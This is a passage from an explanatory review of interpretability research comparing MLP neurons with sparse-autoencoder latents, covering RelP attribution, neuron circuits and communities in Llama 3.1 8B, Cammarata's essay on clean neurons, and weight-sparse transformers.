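This fixes a failure of ordinary gradients. SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 at g = −1.28, where its slope is zero. Activation times gradient therefore assigns g an attribution of zero, although setting g to zero would change SiLU's output by 0.28. With s frozen at 0.22, the estimate is −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which is exactly SiLU's output at that point.

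The product of the two inputs needs a further correction. Suppose g = 2 and u = 3, so that s is 0.88 and the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. The gradient with respect to g is 0.88 × 3, and multiplying it by g gives 5.28. The same calculation for u gives 5.28, so together the inputs would get credit for 10.56, twice the activation. RelP's "half rule" divides both gradients by two, so each input gets 2.64 and the total credit stays the same from layer to layer.

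RelP also freezes the attention weights and the rescaling divisors, as *Circuit Tracing* does. It needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients took ten in this study.

When neurons were ranked by RelP, about 200 of them gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on verb agreement. That is about 0.04 percent of Llama's 458,752 neurons, and roughly the number of latents needed. Neurons also gave small circuits when the ranking used only the original sentences, so the result didn't depend on carefully matched prompts. Tests on two Gemma 2 models with the Gemma Scope dictionaries supported this conclusion.

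Li and Subramani found that task circuits in Gemma 2 2B contained about ten times as many neurons as latents, but they kept the top 10 percent of units for every example, so the circuit sizes don't show how few neurons would have been enough.

Neuron circuits need many connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of 80 percent, which is too many to read in a diagram. These circuits also contain no attention heads, so they don't explain how attention patterns form. Attribution graphs with frozen attention have the same weakness, so it doesn't favour either basis.

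Verb agreement is also an easy case, since the answer depends on one property of one noun.

### Dallas without a transcoder

The question about the capital of the state containing Dallas allows a more direct comparison with attribution graphs. Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used RelP to find every neuron responsible for at least 0.5 percent of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They found 257 such neurons for the Dallas question. They then picked out 23 that had especially meaningful automatic descriptions from Transluce and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

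The same groups had appeared in Anthropic's transcoder graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the model and the units were different. To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each one's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in line with the group's label. With the "Texas" neurons suppressed, for example, Llama named the capital of another state.

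Surprisingly, steering just one neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. The neuron's description is "the phrase *is* when referring to state capitals". Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL on which replacing a single neuron changed the answer. The newer model or the stronger intervention may explain the difference, but a better way of choosing the neuron probably helped too. This neuron had the highest attribution in its group, whereas Huang and colleagues selected theirs partly by description score.

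The match with the transcoder graph is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers already knew which groups to look for and left out 234 of the 257 neurons. They also excluded 12 neurons by hand before they started. Some group names fit their neurons only loosely. For example, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. Choosing the steering factor separately for each group also made the causal test easier to pass. The experiment shows that a person can find steerable intermediate steps without a dictionary, but not that the 23 neurons make up most of the mechanism. Arora and colleagues themselves say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret, which is the problem *ADAG* tries to solve.

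### Groups of neurons that recur

Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur across the examples of a task. But their tasks were human categories such as "Boolean logic", and the model's computation may divide up differently. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead derived the categories from the neurons in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. The team, mostly at the company Goodfire, ran ten million passages from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts through Llama 3.1 8B and looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered together.

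For each passage, they scored every neuron at the last token by

| h · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

where h is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's likeliest next token. They kept the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 per passage. As a check, they compared the top 40 neurons in layer 18 with neurons that other researchers had already linked to arithmetic. The score recovered 17 of the 28 neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

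They then built a co-occurrence graph, in which a line joins two neurons that appear together more often than expected by chance. If two neurons are each in the top five on 1 percent of the ten million passages, they would coincide by chance on about 1,000 passages, give or take about 32. If they actually coincide on 1,300, the excess is more than nine times that margin. The threshold is eight, so a line joins them. A standard clustering algorithm divided the graph into communities of up to 128 neurons, at six levels of detail. The researchers set aside 17 "always on" neurons that ranked highly on more than a fifth of passages.

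Appearing together doesn't prove that neurons do anything together, so each community had to pass three causal tests on new passages. The tests apply to a chosen set of layers and measure how far the next-token probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

- Zeroing the community must change the prediction (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Zeroing every other MLP neuron in those layers, apart from the always-on ones, must leave the prediction nearly intact (at most 0.2).
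- Zeroing all MLP neurons in those layers, again apart from the always-on ones, must change the prediction (at least 0.7).

The last test prevents a false positive. If a set of layers contributes nothing on some passage, the model will do just as well with everything in those layers switched off, so any community would seem to be enough.

The clearest example is a community of six neurons in six layers that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", Llama predicts "essential" with a probability of 75 percent. Without the community, its top prediction becomes "crucial". On 8,000 passages ending in the article "an", selected without regard to whether the community mattered, the median divergences were:

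| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Zero the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Zero all MLP neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-on ones | 0.053 |

Of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers, ten account for nearly all of the relevant effect. Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all of the neurons. The other neurons in those layers may promote words that fit the sentence's meaning but not its grammar, such as "crucial".

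Shilov and colleagues also tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 passages. One neuron in layer 14 accounts for most of the effect when it is the only one left, but removing any one of the six from the full group makes almost no difference. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Another community, which copies words from earlier in the text, lacks this redundancy, and removing a single neuron from it raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

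Thousands of other communities turned up. Here are a few:

| What the community does | Neurons | End of the passage | Top prediction | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses "is" or "are" | 9 | "…into five envelopes so that there" | "are" | "is" |
| Copies a name from context | 7 | "…camouflages as Delta.exe should check the" | "Delta" | "location" |
| Adds | 8 | "…43 active cases (40 at the border and" | "three" | "four" |
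| Multiplies and divides | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | "47" | "43" |
| Holds back one word | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | "fractions" (21%) | "fractions" (74%) |

Most communities have less interesting functions. When GPT-5.6 classified the communities found at one level of granularity, common phrases such as "make up" accounted for 31 percent of the passages they covered, while retrieval and computation accounted for 3 percent.

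Overall, at least one community passed all three tests on 10.3 percent of held-out passages. The figure falls to 8.7 percent if the same community has to pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3 percent if it has to pass in at least twelve. Shuffled communities reached about 3 percent under the loosest criterion, presumably because there are so many combinations of communities and layers that some pass by chance. Subtracting this leaves about 7 percent, which is a better estimate of what the method found.

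The explanation is partial even on those passages, because a community that passes in one layer accounts only for that layer's contribution. Shilov and colleagues also measured and changed neurons only at the last token, so they would miss a neuron that responds to the "2" in "2+5=" and sends that information to later tokens. Their clustering puts each neuron in one group at a time, although a neuron may belong to several mechanisms. So the remaining 90 percent of passages may include many behaviours that depend on few neurons but that the search missed.

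### The cat-and-car neuron

Neither study settles whether the neurons have readable meanings. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most of them do. He had earlier helped establish the opposite view. He co-wrote a 2020 paper that popularized an example of a polysemantic neuron, and he worked on OpenAI's 2023 attempt to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

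The example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. It responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and for years it served as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that, consistent with this, the neuron fires for foxes and pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that V-shaped flames activate it and rounded shapes suppress it.

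These extra images are good evidence for the V shape, because a neuron that detected only "cats and cars" shouldn't respond to a pool table. They don't prove that the V shape fully explains the neuron's responses. If it did, a plain V should activate the neuron as strongly as a cat's face does. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revised version says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common underlying feature. That is a weaker claim than saying it was never a cat-and-car neuron.

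For most of the remaining cases, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training, and then things related to those. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's example of a language-model neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responds to an arbitrary mixture.

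Superposition predicts that unrelated things will share a neuron, because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere, whereas recursive generalisation predicts that the things sharing a neuron will be related, at least in how the network processes them. In one large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that fired on "pr", on some Base64 strings in web addresses and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found words beginning with "pr" in both.

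Cammarata concludes that researchers can study a network's own parts directly, without first untangling them. He expects the work to get easier over time, because the neurons already understood limit what their neighbours could mean. He thinks a broad concept such as "deception" may be a poor search target, because the parts that produce deceptive behaviour could be much more specific. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that the essay separates its observations from its explanations and its more speculative hopes. Cammarata calls the whole argument a working hypothesis.

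Even if he is right about neurons, the model may still have superposition. Llama 3.1 8B has 112 times as many neurons as its residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output directions have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream could still be useful even if every neuron represented a single concept.

### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

News coverage of the essay concentrated on three numbers:

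| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| What counts as success | A description with a high enough score | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Share | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

A pole is one end of a neuron's range, so a neuron that takes both positive and negative values has two. The Qwen audit classified another 7 percent of poles as having two related jobs and 2 to 4 percent as not yet understood. Mowshowitz warns that going from 1.7 to 90 percent isn't a like-for-like improvement, and there are several reasons to agree with him.

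The main one is that the criterion changed. The 1.7 percent seems to count neurons whose description scored about 0.7 or more, since Atkinson and Feucht put 98.5 percent of them below 0.718. That threshold tests whether a short phrase predicts the neuron's activations. The new audits ask whether the neuron has one main job, which is a much easier standard to meet. Imagine a neuron whose main job covers 60 percent of its activations, and which fires on 60 percent of the text that fits the description. If it always fires at the same strength, the correlation over ordinary text is about

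√(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6

This neuron would fail the 2023 threshold but could easily count as having one main job.

Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also raises the Qwen figure. A neuron that responds to legal citations at its positive pole and recipes at its negative pole counts as two clean poles, even though it has two unrelated meanings. If 90 percent of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, both are clean in only 81 percent of neurons. Counting the poles separately is reasonable, and Choi and colleagues did the same for Llama, but OpenAI did not in 2023.

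The explainers have also improved. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote each description with no person checking alternatives, whereas Cammarata worked with much newer AI tools. Part of the increase therefore reflects the better explainer more than GPT-2 XL, whose weights haven't changed. Cammarata would probably agree, since he lists bad tools among the causes of apparent polysemanticity.

The sample size is a smaller concern. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so chance couldn't turn a true rate of 2 percent into 70 percent. A fair comparison would apply one criterion to both years' descriptions. For example, the new descriptions could go through the old simulator and scoring procedure, or the people who judged the new ones could judge the old ones too, without knowing which were which.

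### How loose is "one main job"?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting, but IBTimes UK quotes him as saying it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

The objection is serious. Cammarata proposes treating a neuron's two or three meanings as a group, on the grounds that they are similar to the network. But if the only evidence of similarity is that they share a neuron, no neuron could count against the theory. The "pr" neuron avoids this circularity because anyone can check whether the decoded strings contain "pr". The chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" is harder to judge from the finished neuron, though checkpoints saved during training could show whether the offshoots appeared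 in that order.

A determined interpreter may also find a common theme in almost anything. One control would be to mix the activating passages of two unrelated neurons and present them as coming from one. If the auditors found "one main job" for many of these mixtures, the 90 percent estimate would mean much less. Without such a control, the estimate is hard to interpret, as description scores were before researchers tried them on randomised models.

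The loose definition also doesn't solve the old practical problem of labelling neurons. Someone who reads the label "iy" wouldn't expect the neuron to fire on "do it yourself". The history may explain why the two share a neuron, but a description must mention both to predict the neuron's behaviour.

According to the Hindustan Times, Nanda also worries that we may be able to understand part of what a neuron does but find it hard to guarantee that nothing is missing. A neuron for pointed objects might be part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and we couldn't tell this from either label. Sparse autoencoder latents have the same problem, so this is an argument against relying on labels of single units, whether they are neurons or latents.

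Reactions elsewhere varied. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called the essay a possible "major moment in scientific history". Mowshowitz quotes another observer, who noticed that people outside interpretability were much more excited than researchers in the field, including Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary. Mowshowitz himself calls the essay an important update but thinks its supporters got carried away.

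When the essay appeared, its language-model results were preliminary, and Cammarata promised a technical companion paper. In November, he and four colleagues at Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token uses only a few of many small MLP networks. Tigges and colleagues work out a neuron's role from the smaller circuits that feed it, and their short descriptions of the neuron predict its strong activations. Shilov and colleagues describe the work as evidence that computation in the model depends on few neurons.

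That goes beyond the essay, because a description that predicts activations can still be wrong. Strong activations are the easiest part, though, because unrelated meanings or offshoots would most likely appear among the weaker ones.

### Building the sparsity in

Researchers can train a model to have simple circuits instead of looking for them in an ordinary model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (November 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

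This reduces the number of connections, which were the hardest part of the neuron circuits for verb agreement to read. One of the tasks was to close a string of Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit first separates the fact that a quotation mark has occurred from whether it was single or double. An attention head then finds the earlier mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A person can follow every connection in this circuit, and removing its few parts makes the model fail at the task. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well.

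For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits easier to read but the model less capable. A larger model can recover some of that loss, but the researchers could not keep the circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, while Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion. They estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of similar ability, which makes the method impractical for commercial models.

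The sparse models may be more useful for studying what mechanisms look like than for replacing ordinary models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also have early results from training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. This could help explain a model people use. But the sparse model would be a substitute for the dense one, so researchers would have to check how closely the two match, as they do with transcoders.

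### What each basis is good for

Neurons are already part of the model, so a researcher studying a new model, or 50 checkpoints from its training, doesn't need to train a dictionary for each layer of each one. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, so a graph made of them needs no error nodes for the MLP layers. Using neurons also avoids splitting, absorption and dependence on the autoencoder's random seed.

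Newer architectures may also favour neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLP layers let a model represent more features while keeping activations sparse, and that mixture-of-experts models go further by using only part of the network at a time. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) offers some theoretical support by studying MLPs trained on data from distinct clusters, each with its own rule for predicting the answer. During training, many neurons specialised in one cluster and rarely fired on the others, although the training data didn't label the clusters. Gating reduced the amount of data needed. Natural text doesn't fall into such neat clusters, so this is only a possible reason why neurons in real models might be readable.

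Much of the older evidence against neurons comes from models without gating. For example, Bricken and colleagues' neuron for citations and Korean text came from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, where the pressure to use each neuron for several features was far greater than in Llama. But Llama 3.1 8B is gated, and its most active neurons still did far worse than latents in Paulo and colleagues' tests. The same model has small neuron circuits for verb agreement. These results are compatible because the neurons most active on a token may not be the ones that most influence the answer, and a circuit can be small even if its neurons are hard to describe.

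Latents have a clear advantage where a neuron mixes several things. *DUNE* (2026) divides neurons into subunits and gives three examples from a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters. One neuron responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose. Another responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software. A third responds to mathematical notation and to everyday prose, yet its single description scored 0.93. The subunits of these neurons show narrower patterns, such as music releases, cell biology and sports scores. These are three chosen examples from one layer of a very small model, and Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons. But they show that a researcher can split up a neuron that mixes several things without replacing the whole layer with a dictionary.

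Neurons exist only inside MLP layers, so they can't be used to describe the residual stream or the attention outputs. In Arora and colleagues' tests, sparse autoencoders gave smaller circuits there than raw coordinates did. A researcher who wants to know what an attention head moves from "Mary" to the end of a sentence, or what the residual stream contains halfway through the model, still needs latents or some other learned directions.

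It is also unclear whether cross-layer transcoders, the best current dictionaries, would do better than neurons. *Circuit Tracing* compared them with neurons selected by how strongly they fired. Arora and colleagues point out that it didn't try the obvious alternative of keeping the tracing method and replacing only the latents with neurons. Their own comparison used ordinary sparse autoencoders, not cross-layer transcoders. They ask that every new dictionary method be compared with MLP neurons as a baseline, which seems reasonable because neurons take much less compute.

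Neurons now seem the sensible place to start when tracing a particular answer through the MLP layers of a current model. If an important neuron has no description that passes testing, the researcher can split that neuron or train a dictionary for its layer, already knowing what the extra work needs to explain.
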